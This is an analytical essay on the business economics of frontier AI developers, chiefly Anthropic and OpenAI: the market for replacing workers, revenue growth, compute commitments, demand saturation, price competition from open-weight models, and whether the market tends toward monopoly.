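Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, argues that companies want AGI in particular because it could replace workers completely. Ordinary AI can already make workers more productive and displace some of them. Only AGI could do all of any office worker's job, and with robots it could do many manual jobs as well. Labour is a large part of the cost of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year, so a company that captured even a small part of it would earn trillions.

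Aguirre also thinks that few individuals would spend thousands of dollars a year on a tool that makes them more productive, but that their employers would gladly spend as much to replace them. On this view, a developer that sells replacements for workers is competing for payrolls, which are far larger than the software budgets that pay for tools.

Mechanize, a start-up that Epoch AI's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu launched in 2025 to automate all work, has openly made the same calculation. It described its potential market as the wages of everyone in the world, which it put at about $60 trillion a year, including $18 trillion in the United States (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*).

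An example shows how much depends on the share that AI companies could capture.

**Assumption: AI developers collect 1% of the world's wage bill.**

One percent of $60 trillion is $600 billion a year. Developers might earn that much if their AI did 5% of all paid work at a fifth of what the workers cost. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate, so $600 billion would be more than five times their current revenue. A single company that collected all of it would need an operating margin of only 3.3% to make $20 billion a year.

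The result depends on the 1% figure, which is a guess. At 0.1%, the total would be $60 billion, less than the two companies already receive. Aguirre's "trillions" would require at least 3.3%. The two companies' current revenue equals about 0.18% of world wages, and they earned it with models that cannot yet replace most workers. So companies can earn tens of billions of dollars without AGI, though earning trillions might require it.

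Aguirre's point about who pays is weaker than his point about the size of the market. At $600 a day and 250 working days a year, the median OpenAI researcher uses $150,000 of AI annually at list prices. That is as much as many professionals earn, and OpenAI still employs the researcher. OpenAI's true cost is lower than the list price, but an employer may be willing to spend a salary's worth on a tool when the person using it is productive enough. An employer would also pay at most a worker's wage for an AI replacement, and the price could fall far below that if two developers sell equally good ones.

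Besiroglu has argued that automation could raise wages, because people would be more valuable in the roles that AI cannot fill. In that case, AI companies could grow rich while total wages also grew.

Aguirre believes that companies and governments want money, but also control over who gets the most powerful systems and how they are used. A developer that wants this control might keep spending on research even if expected sales no longer justified it.

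### Products that already sell

A more ordinary explanation is that AGI is a slogan, and the companies spend on research to improve what customers buy and keep up in a fast-moving software market. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) credits Anthropic's commercial lead in 2026 to Claude Code, its agent for programmers. OpenAI has added advertising to ChatGPT. Businesses also pay for help with documents, spreadsheets and customer service, and a slightly better model can win those customers from a rival.

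At MiniMax, the Hailuo video models' similar shares of training spending and revenue are not independent evidence that spending follows sales. Denain and Wu estimate that Hailuo 02 took about 40% of the company's spending on final training runs, and Hailuo brought in 32.7% of its revenue. But they had little information about the model's training, and they defended their estimate partly by pointing to Hailuo's share of revenue.

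The success of coding tools also does not settle what the research spending is for. A coding agent is Anthropic's best-known product and the main tool for automating AI research, so a company would spend heavily on it whether it wanted to sell products or automate research.

A company's choices when it runs short of compute are more revealing. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic could have moved chips from research to customers and avoided much of the extra cost of short-term compute, but it kept the research going and reported an operating loss. This suggests that Anthropic sees research as more than a use for spare capacity. But a company that cared only about coding sales might have done the same if it feared it would lose its customers to a rival's next model within months.

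OpenAI's forecast for 2028 is harder to explain by existing products. If it spends $121 billion on research compute and burns $85 billion in total, the rest of its business must bring in about $36 billion more than it costs. That business would be highly profitable if OpenAI could keep its customers with a modest research budget. Some of the research compute would be needed to keep up with competitors, but planning to spend more than three times the surplus on it makes sense only if OpenAI expects research to open markets much larger than the ones it has.

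Anthropic's spending can be explained without such an expectation, because sales of existing products now cover its whole compute bill. Its leaders may be as committed to automated research as OpenAI's, but its accounts would look much the same if they were not. A clearer test will come when one of these companies has a bad year and must cut spending. A company that mainly wanted to sell coding tools and advertising would probably cut its long-range research before those products.

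### Why both aims favour general models

To replace workers, a system must be general, because most jobs involve many different tasks. If a system can do 18 of an accounts clerk's 20 tasks, the employer saves time but still needs a clerk. The employer saves the whole salary only when the system can also do the last two, which are likely to be the odd cases that nobody wrote instructions for. Automating research is even more demanding because it requires deciding what is worth trying, which is the part of the work that agents at OpenAI do least.

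Trying to sell better products also often leads developers towards general systems. A coding agent has to understand vague requests, read documentation, operate other software and explain what it did. These abilities are useful in other jobs, so a developer that improves its coding agent also gets a better assistant for lawyers and accountants. It can then sell one model to every industry and spread the cost of research over all of them. Aguirre similarly argues that a company with a general system doesn't have to choose a sector, because it can try them all.

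Product sales can also favour specialised models, as with Hailuo, when customers want one thing and a smaller system does it more cheaply. A developer that earned its income from coding and office work could therefore keep much of it under a restriction on generality, provided the rule still allowed those skills. A developer whose investors had funded it to replace most workers would have far more reason to fight the restriction, because it could no longer deliver the main thing they had paid for.

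OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that when one model is restricted, researchers might quickly move most of its compute to other work. After early signs that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the company required staff to run it only in more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, fell by 59.2%. OpenAI found that other models' share of the chips grew enough to make up about 85% of the drop. This was only one week under the company's own rules, and a government's limits might work differently.

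## Whether revenue can grow enough to yield tens of billions in profit

To make $30 billion a year in operating profit, a frontier developer would need annual revenue of $200 billion at a 15% margin, or $100 billion at a 30% margin. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion. At the 15% adjusted margin it reported for that quarter, it would make about $10 billion a year, half the minimum for a highly profitable company.

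Even that figure is generous, because it assumes one quarter's results will hold for a full year and uses the adjusted margin. If share-based pay is counted as an expense and only the donation charges are excluded, the margin was about 8.5%, which would produce less than $6 billion in profit a year.

| Operating margin | Revenue needed for a $20 billion profit | Revenue needed for a $30 billion profit |
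|---|---|---|
| 8.5% (Anthropic's third quarter, leaving out only donations) | $235 billion | $353 billion |
| 15% | $133 billion | $200 billion |
| 30% | $67 billion | $100 billion |

Starting from $68 billion, revenue would reach $200 billion in ten years if it grew by 11% a year. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone. At the 8.5% margin, the company would need $353 billion in revenue, which would take growth of 18% a year, still slow for this industry. A developer could fall well short of its own hopes and still become highly profitable, provided its margin held and it stayed in business long enough.

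### Where the revenue could come from

Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) name four end markets for AI in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Developers can sell to businesses, consumers or governments, or use their models internally and make money some other way.

People in the industry generally expect businesses to be the largest market, and for Anthropic they already are. Business customers who pay by usage accounted for about $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, a figure Rijo quotes from the filing, which means that customers it had a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. Its total revenue rose about twelvefold over the year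 to the third quarter, which suggests that most of the growth came from customers it already had.

Gertz and Kilcrease cite US Census Bureau surveys in which only 18% of American businesses used AI for any function, and only slightly more expected to within six months. Many of the rest could become customers, but legal and cybersecurity teams described by Gertz and Kilcrease forbid AI or confine it to low-risk tasks, and insurers have begun to exclude it from their general liability policies. Businesses mostly use AI for programming and back-office work such as IT support. Gertz and Kilcrease think the largest gains could come from manufacturing and other production, where developers have sold much less so far.

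Consumers generate revenue through subscriptions, advertising and commissions on shopping. If they supply half of OpenAI's $10 billion a quarter, they bring in $20 billion a year, or at most about $200 for each of its 100 million or more paying users. At that rate, OpenAI would need 500 million paying users to reach $100 billion a year in consumer revenue. It could instead earn more from people who pay nothing, as Google and Meta do, but every chatbot answer requires expensive computing. Gertz and Kilcrease cite Sora, OpenAI's video app, which was popular at first but failed because it cost more to run than it earned.

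OpenAI has been moving towards business customers. It had more than 9 million paying business users by February 2026, according to its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). In the investor documents that Gertz and Kilcrease cite, OpenAI expected businesses to provide around 40% of its revenue by 2030. Businesses already provide about half, although the two figures may be based on different definitions of business and consumer revenue.

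Governments buy AI for much the same reasons as businesses, and also for military and police work. American developers may find this market harder to expand abroad, because many foreign governments want independence from American suppliers through "sovereign AI", with data centres on their own soil and models under their own control.

### Running businesses instead of selling access

In 2019 Altman said that OpenAI had no plans to make revenue, and that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn investors a return. Gertz and Kilcrease take the idea seriously as a business strategy. A developer whose model was good at picking stocks might reasonably make the trades itself instead of selling access to the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, began as a side project of a trading firm that used AI in its own trading.

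The idea makes most sense where knowledge loses value as it spreads. If one trader knows that a share is 1% too cheap, that trader can buy quietly and keep most of the gain. If ten traders know, they bid the price up at once and together make less than the one would have made alone. A developer that sells its best model to every trading firm therefore reduces the model's value.

Few industries work like this, and trading alone is probably too small. If the world's trading firms earn about $200 billion a year before costs, a rough figure, a developer would have to take a tenth of the whole market to bring in $20 billion, before paying its own costs. Drug development could bring in more, but a new drug typically takes about ten years to reach patients, so a developer that started now would earn little from it within the decade. Even with a better model, it would still need laboratories, clinical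 trials and regulatory approval.

An internal business would also have to earn more from its chips than Anthropic earns by using them to serve customers. At a gross margin of 80%, every dollar of computing used to serve customers brings in five dollars of revenue. An internal business might also drive away customers that it competed with. The approach suits Google and Meta better, because they can use their models to target advertisements in businesses they already own. For Anthropic and OpenAI, it looks like a supplement to sales. If it grew, it would complicate regulation, because rules on selling or releasing models would not cover a model used only inside the company. Gertz and Kilcrease suggest requiring companies to disclose the risks of such models to the government.

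### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to spend

Anthropic owes much of the money under its compute commitments even if its sales disappoint. The total rose slightly, to $900.9 billion, in an amended filing of November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, an average of $106 billion a year, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, an average of about $30 billion a year.

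Anthropic's freedom to cancel differs greatly between suppliers. The terms below come from the October prospectus, as described in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The amounts for the three cloud companies are updated figures from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
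| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceX's AI division | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once fixed periods end in early 2027 |

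If Anthropic uses less of Google's or Amazon's capacity than it promised, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. But as Sean points out, Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so a late data centre also delays payment. Anthropic has also leased equipment through the chipmaker Broadcom for about $161.2 billion, and neither side can cancel unless the other defaults. That figure comes from KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the prospectus. About 80% of the $518 billion in that draft was either impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use.

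The total may still be too low. Zinner describes a further plan, which Anthropic left out of its table of commitments, to buy $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity on Google's chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Adding it would bring the total above $1 trillion.

OpenAI has published no comparable list. In a July 2026 presentation, it planned to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. It had told investors about $600 billion in February, though that figure may have covered compute alone. In September, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compared $750 billion for OpenAI with $517 billion for Anthropic. In late 2025, OpenAI had spoken of up to $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years, according to Smith (2025), in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses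 through 2028*. The fairest comparison through 2030 is probably OpenAI's $856 billion against Anthropic's $451.6 billion, although OpenAI's figure is a plan, not a contract, and it could still drop part of it.

### Why the contracts raise both the profits and the danger

Anthropic signs long contracts because capacity is scarce and short-term compute costs more. It has said the price difference is significant but has not given a figure. If long contracts were 30% cheaper, a figure assumed here for illustration, using them for the third quarter's $5.0 billion of short-term compute would have raised Anthropic's profit by $1.5 billion and its adjusted margin from 15% to about 24%. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects savings of this kind as its dedicated data centres open.

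Because Anthropic's chip bill is fixed, its costs also change little when sales rise or fall, so most of any change in revenue goes to profit. Yet many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn. In June 2026 customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, less than a sixth of the $70.7 billion Anthropic owes in the year from October.

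**Assumptions: from October 2026 to the end of 2030, Anthropic pays the $451.6 billion it expects to owe and signs no new contracts, and its other cash costs stay at 27% of revenue, as in the third quarter.**

| Average revenue a year | Total revenue over the period | Left after other costs | Left after compute commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $68 billion (no growth) | $289 billion | $211 billion | −$241 billion |
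| $146 billion | $620 billion | $453 billion | About zero |
| $200 billion | $850 billion | $620 billion | $169 billion |

If its revenue did not grow, Anthropic would fall $241 billion short. Its September reserves of $146.6 billion, plus about $118 billion before fees from its November share sales, would just about last until 2031, but it would still owe about $449 billion under its contracts for later years. If revenue averaged $200 billion a year, the same contracts would leave it with a surplus of about $40 billion a year. These are cash figures, so they are only a rough guide to profit.

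To average $146 billion, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 38% a year and reach an annual rate of nearly $270 billion by the end of 2030. Williams likewise concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its spending. Growing 38% a year is much harder than growing 11% a year, which would bring a $30 billion profit within a decade. But with 11% growth, Anthropic might be unable to pay its suppliers, even though it would be a great success by ordinary standards.

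If Anthropic were running out of cash, it could cancel the SpaceX contract, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. It could rent out spare chips, although other companies would be trying to do the same if demand for AI had weakened generally. It could also ask Google, Amazon and Microsoft for easier terms. They own shares in Anthropic and would lose more if it went bankrupt than if it paid them late.

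Some of Anthropic's other financial support would weaken when the company needed it. Zinner reports that Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion in further financing, but can defer money that depends on Anthropic meeting revenue targets. Amazon's offer of up to $15 billion depends on Anthropic reaching milestones for computing capacity, which it might not want to do if it already had too much capacity.

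EconoTimes reports that in December 2025 Amodei said Anthropic plans its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. If it still does, the company sees a roughly 90% chance of growing faster than its contracts require. But it signed most of those contracts later, after its fastest quarters of growth, when its forecasts may have put the 10th percentile too high.

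### How earlier forecasts turned out

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported on financial forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI had given investors. Smith summarises them, and several can now be checked, a year later.

| Forecast reported in November 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Anthropic would break even in 2028 | Operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, then a loss in the third |
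| Anthropic would burn cash equal to a third of its 2026 revenue | Positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 |
| OpenAI would spend about $22 billion in 2025, on revenue of $13 billion | Costs of $34 billion, on revenue of $13.07 billion |
| OpenAI would burn cash equal to 57% of its 2026 revenue | OpenAI now expects nearly 130% |

OpenAI predicted its 2025 revenue well and beat its own target, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Its cost forecasts were much less accurate. Part of the gap between forecast and actual costs in 2025 may exist because the $22 billion forecast excluded stock compensation and other non-cash costs. That can't explain the gap for 2026, because OpenAI's forecast and its latest estimate both measure cash.

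Anthropic's sales, by contrast, grew far faster than it had planned. It probably made a profit early because it couldn't buy compute fast enough to spend the extra revenue. When it bought more capacity at a high price in the third quarter, it went back to a loss. Its second-quarter profit is good evidence of demand, but weaker evidence of what it will earn once its suppliers can provide enough compute.

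OpenAI now forecasts revenue of about $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026, and cash burn of $40 billion, according to Dina. To reach $35 billion this year, it needs about $12.6 billion in the fourth quarter. To reach $105 billion next year, its revenue would have to grow by about 32% in every quarter of 2027. Revenue grew by nearly 50% in the latest quarter but only about 18% in the one before. In its July presentation, OpenAI forecast revenue of $350 billion for 2030, up from the $200 billion it was forecasting in 2025. At a 15% margin, that would yield a profit of more than $50 billion, but in the same presentation OpenAI forecast that it would use up $278 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030.

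Independent forecasters have a better record on revenue, at least over short periods. Epoch AI fitted simple exponential trends to both companies' annualised revenue, with Anthropic's growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. If those trends continued, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI around August 2026, at about $43 billion, with a 90% range from February 2026 to April 2027. Anthropic passed OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, within that range. The companies' own budgets were more cautious. Investors had heard that OpenAI was planning for about 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and Anthropic for fourfold or less, and both have grown faster than planned.

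Epoch AI presents its trend as an extrapolation and cautions that growth of this kind often fails to follow one. The trend plainly cannot continue for long. If OpenAI's revenue kept growing 3.4-fold a year from its third-quarter rate, it would pass $5 trillion a year in 2030, about a twentieth of the present world economy. The method worked for a few months ahead because it didn't require predicting when growth would slow, which is the main question for the next ten years.

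Anthropic's share price reflects a longer-term forecast by investors with money at stake. The company was worth about $1.4 trillion in early December. If shareholders want a return of 10% a year and expect the shares to sell for 25 times annual profit in 2036, Anthropic would have to be worth about $3.6 trillion by then and earn about $145 billion a year after tax. Because a share price averages over good and bad outcomes, it would also fit an even chance of earning $290 billion a year or nothing. Either way, investors as a group are betting on far more than $20 billion a year, though they are doing so during a boom.

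### The case that demand is close to its limit

The best evidence that customers are reaching their limit comes from Ramp, which issues business payment cards and can see what its customers spend. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that spending by the heaviest AI spenders among more than 85,000 American businesses peaked in July 2026. Ramp's October figures show almost no growth in AI spending in August or September, according to 许's *AI交易裂缝扩大*. Spending set a record in early October, but it was only 1.5% above the August peak. The share of businesses paying for AI rose by just 0.62 percentage points in September, to 55.9%.

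So much revenue depends on the heaviest spenders that a stall in their spending would be serious. In Ramp's data, 1% of customers provide 80% of what businesses pay Anthropic and OpenAI. 许 also cites an estimate by YipitData, a market research firm, that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers provided 46% of its revenue in August, up from 25% a year earlier. Many heavy spenders are start-ups that depend on investors' money. The investment firm Coatue, for example, has backed both Anthropic and the company behind the coding tool Cursor, which pays to use Anthropic's models. If investors became cautious, the start-ups would have less to spend on AI, and Anthropic's revenue and share price could fall together.

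Customers have also started to watch what they spend on AI. In July, ABC News' *AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026) described employers who had encouraged staff to use as much AI as possible, then found that costs rose without a similar rise in productivity. Developers bill by the token, a small piece of text, and token use is still climbing steeply. But prices have fallen, and when a price halves, usage must more than double for revenue to grow. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues from Ramp's data that buyers are very sensitive to price and that the supposedly unlimited demand for AI may exist only when it is almost free. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, draws the same warning from falling token prices.

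This slowdown is compatible with the third-quarter results, in which Anthropic's revenue rose 47% and OpenAI's nearly 50%, because a quarter's total can rise sharply even if monthly revenue stops growing early in the quarter. Anthropic was already taking in about $3.9 billion a month in late May, and it averaged $5.7 billion a month from July to September. Most of that increase could have come in June and July, with little growth afterwards. Price cuts explain only a small part of the slowdown. They reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, according to Nolan, compared with the quarter's $5.4 billion increase.

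OpenAI's sales show less sign of saturation. Its run rate of about $50 billion in October was about 25% above its third-quarter average, so its sales were still growing when Ramp's customers had stopped increasing their spending. Ramp's customers may also be unrepresentative of the largest companies, which often buy AI through their cloud contracts, and of buyers outside the United States.

Two flat months are a short record, and a better model can end such a pause. One probably did that summer, when OpenAI's own researchers began using agents more, though paying customers might respond less because those researchers were not paying for their use. Still, the argument for saturation is much stronger for sales of today's models than for sales over the next ten years.

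Anthropic could afford to wait some time for better models to revive demand. If its revenue stayed at $68 billion a year until autumn 2028, it would use up roughly $90 billion of its reserves, assuming payments after the first year are spread evenly. After that, it would need about $160 billion a year in revenue, more than twice the current level, to cover its costs and the compute it has already ordered.

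## Whether competition would take the profits away

A developer could sell $200 billion of AI a year and still make little profit if competitors forced its prices down to the cost of running its models. While it has the best model, it can charge far more than that, because customers can't get the same work done elsewhere. When a rival releases a model that is about as good, customers can demand a lower price or leave. The developer will usually cut its price, since it has already spent the research money and any price above the running cost is better than no sale. The rival has the same incentive, so prices fall until they barely cover the cost of running the models, and neither company recovers what it spent on research.

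Open-weight models can push prices lower still. When a developer publishes a model's weights, any cloud company can run the model for customers, and it has no research costs to recover. If the only competitors were two developers that had each spent billions, they might avoid undercutting each other because both would prefer high prices.

### Six months ahead or one

Suppose firm A spends $5 billion developing a model that customers will use for a year. They pay $2 billion a month for it, and serving them costs $0.5 billion a month, so A has $1.5 billion a month to put towards recovering its development costs. Then firm B releases an equally good model, and the price immediately drops to the cost of serving.

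| Billions of dollars | Earned while ahead | Earned afterwards | Left after development costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month lead | 9.0 | 0 | +4.0 |
| One-month lead | 1.5 | 0 | −3.5 |
| One-month lead, but 30% of customers stay at the old price | 1.5 | 5.0 | +1.5 |

The model earns 1.8 times its development cost (the m in Amodei's formula) with a six-month lead, but only 0.3 times with a one-month lead. A breaks even if B takes about 101 days to catch up.

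Customers who stay can make up for a short lead. If just over a fifth of A's customers kept paying the old price, perhaps because switching was too much trouble, A would break even with a lead of only a month.

### How far behind the rivals are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A 93-day lead would leave firm A about $0.4 billion short of its development cost, while a 177-day lead would give it a surplus of $3.7 billion.

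Most other estimates of the lag are longer than 93 days. Epoch AI found an average of four months in early 2026 on an index that combines many tests. Its *Open-weight models*, a list of earlier work, gives about three months for October 2025 and about seven months for a 2026 test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in computer security at six to seven months in October 2026.

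*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to published questions, deliberately or not, and a customer's own work is more like a private test, so the lag that matters for profits is probably longer than 93 days. Two other comparisons also suggest a larger gap. In November, VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026) reported that new tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models, suggested Chinese open-weight models were weaker than people had estimated. Kimi K3.1 Pro also trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*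 (2026).

Followers can save time through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Fast Company Middle East reports that someone allegedly prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to learn how it works. It also quotes Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, who thinks "the moat is shrinking" and the gap between open and closed models is closing fast. But Epoch AI found that the average lag grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026.

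An average may also be the wrong measure. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In its account, one developer finds something new at the start of each era and pulls ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. If this is right, a leader makes most of its money in the first months of an era, and its long-term profits depend on how often a new era begins.

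Frontier companies compete with other closed developers as well as with open-weight models, and the closed developers are usually closer behind. The OECD brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* covers both kinds, and counts a developer as being at the frontier if no one offers a better model for the same price. Over three years, the number of developers at the frontier rose from two to eight, and a developer typically stayed there for only a few months.

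### What has happened to prices

The OECD's price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. The index adjusts for quality, so it also falls when the same money buys a better model. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which cost $10 per million input tokens, and its more capable successor, GPT-5, which cost $1.25.

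Open-weight models are often cheaper still. In January 2025, Epoch AI found that R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. More recently, a report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, also found Chinese models far cheaper to use than American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Anthropic's prices have fallen less than those in the market as a whole. Price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by $600 million, or 3.4%. The OECD index fell by about 16% in an average quarter, although it counts improvements in quality and Anthropic's figure doesn't. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have put pressure on Anthropic.

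The sum was small, but it slightly exceeded the quarter's operating loss. If customers had bought just as much at the old prices, Anthropic would have broken even. A further 15% price cut, with no increase in usage, would have eliminated its adjusted profit.

In March 2026, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* predicted that prices would rise, arguing that developers were attracting customers with subsidised prices, as Uber and Amazon once did, and would have to charge more when they went public. But in the week Anthropic's shares began trading, The Information's *Anthropic Is Pushing New Products, and Big Discounts* reported that the company was offering big discounts and trying to expand beyond coding. Faisal (2026), relaying the report in *Anthropic Is Offering 30% Discounts to Win Bigger AI Budgets*, wrote that some of its largest customers could get more than 30% off, and some could get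 credits of up to $2,000 per user.

At a gross margin of 80%, a 30% discount removes 37.5% of the gross profit on a sale. Anthropic gives its steepest discounts only to customers who can prove they spend a set share of their AI budget with it. The company seems to be using discounts to win customer loyalty in markets where it has little so far.

### What could protect a leader's profit

Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz attributes largely to its models being weaker for a time relative to its competitors'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions concerns about how long Anthropic keeps customers' data and a possible seasonal dip. Revenue still rose by 47%, so losing ground for a few months slowed growth without driving away most customers. Falling behind for longer could do more damage,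 because companies need time to test a new supplier and move their work.

Customers are slower to switch to a competitor when an AI product is built into their work. PitchBook argues that Anthropic's real protection is Claude Code, which had 54% of the business market for AI coding. Customers have built it into their systems for testing and releasing software and their procedures for complying with regulations. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, while the cost of switching does not fade in the same way.

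This is plausible for coding, and the ninefold growth in spending by Anthropic's existing customers fits it. But customers who spend more on a product may still be able to leave. Many can cut their use with little notice, and some coding tools let them switch models without changing anything else. A good coding agent could even do much of the work of moving a company to a competitor. According to the OECD, though, security worries could make switching harder and lead customers to buy AI and security together. That would favour Microsoft and Google more than Anthropic.

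A shortage of compute also keeps prices up. If every chip is in use, a rival with a cheaper model cannot take on many new customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Cloud companies are building quickly in response. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and expected to spend $660 billion in 2026, according to the OECD. If the new capacity arrives as demand slows, developers with idle chips will have a strong incentive to cut prices.

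OpenAI has the best-known brand, with more than 900 million people using ChatGPT, but most pay nothing. In February 2026, personal subscriptions made up 28% of companies' spending on OpenAI's chat products, according to Ramp data cited by Axios. This suggests that many employees had chosen ChatGPT themselves, which is one sign that the brand is worth something. That advantage is smaller because Google can put Gemini in front of everyone who uses its search engine.

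As a developer grows, it should be able to spread its research costs over more customers. But so far, developers have used the extra revenue to do more research, and in 2025 research compute made up about the same share of spending at Anthropic as at the much smaller MiniMax. As a result, the largest developers have research budgets that few can match. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

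That advantage lasts less time than one might expect. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget would need about 27 months to afford the same model. Open-weight developers are only three to ten months behind, so they must also be catching up in other ways, such as distillation, copying published methods and skipping experiments that failed elsewhere. The comparison is rough because the best open-weight models come from several companies with different budgets.

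### If progress slows

A slowdown would reduce the research developers need to do, but it would also give their competitors time to catch up. Business software companies often keep 20% to 30% of their revenue as operating profit, largely because their customers find it expensive to change supplier. AI developers depend more on having a better model to keep customers. If models stopped improving, competitors could distil the best ones, and customers would choose mainly on price. AI might then become like electricity, which everyone needs but which sells for little more than it costs to produce.

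Agents add to this pressure because they use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. When AI takes up more of a company's budget, the company has more reason to look for a cheaper supplier. At a 3% profit margin, a developer would need annual revenue of $667 billion, nearly ten times Anthropic's current rate, to make a profit of $20 billion.

Suppose slower progress cuts Firm A's annual research bill from $5 billion to $1 billion but also removes its lead. If all its customers are free to leave, A loses $1 billion a year. If 30% stay at the old price, A earns $5.4 billion from them before research costs and $4.4 billion after, which is more than it made with a six-month lead and the larger research bill. A slowdown could therefore bring a developer large profits or ruinous losses, depending on how many customers stay.

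Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, doubts that open-weight models will catch up at all. It argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open-weight models are always catching up on the previous set. Many people still pay for the most intelligent model even though cheaper ones have improved. However, the newsletter expects open-weight models to stay close in coding, the market Anthropic depends on most, because public code is plentiful and a computer can check the results.

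The argument from Interconnects applies only if progress continues. Even if it does, many customers, such as accountants who need invoices sorted, may not need the best model. Gertz and Kilcrease say it is very uncertain how much of the market "good enough" AI will take.

A better objection to the comparison with electricity is that some commodity producers are very profitable. When oil is expensive, a country that can pump it cheaply earns the difference between its own costs and the market price. An AI developer with unusually efficient models or its own chips could do the same. Google, which designs its own chips, is better placed for this than Anthropic or OpenAI.

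A developer could cut its research budget as soon as progress slowed, while competitors would need months to match its models and customers would need longer to switch. Its first year after a slowdown might therefore be its most profitable ever, but that year's profits would be poor evidence of what it could earn for the rest of the decade.

### Whether a few firms will control the market

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Some legal scholars think AI is one, because training a model costs a great deal and answering one more question costs very little. They also expect the leading company to collect more data from its users, use the data to improve its models and attract still more users.

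Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, argue that rivals can catch up with a leading AI company. They point out that OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023, and that DeepSeek trained a better one in late 2024 for just over $5 million. Capability rises slowly with computing power, so a follower that spends much less can build a model that is nearly as good. They think user data matters less than it used to, because developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on tasks with checkable answers. They also note that Google had the key invention, the money and the computers in 2017 and looked like the obvious monopolist, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

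Their case that followers can catch up cheaply is stronger than their case that leading costs little. They compare a training cost of perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5 with OpenAI's annual revenue of more than $10 billion. But the final training run is a small part of research spending, and OpenAI's whole research budget in 2025 was larger than its revenue. A company that wants to stay in front has to pay for that research, while followers can avoid much of the cost.

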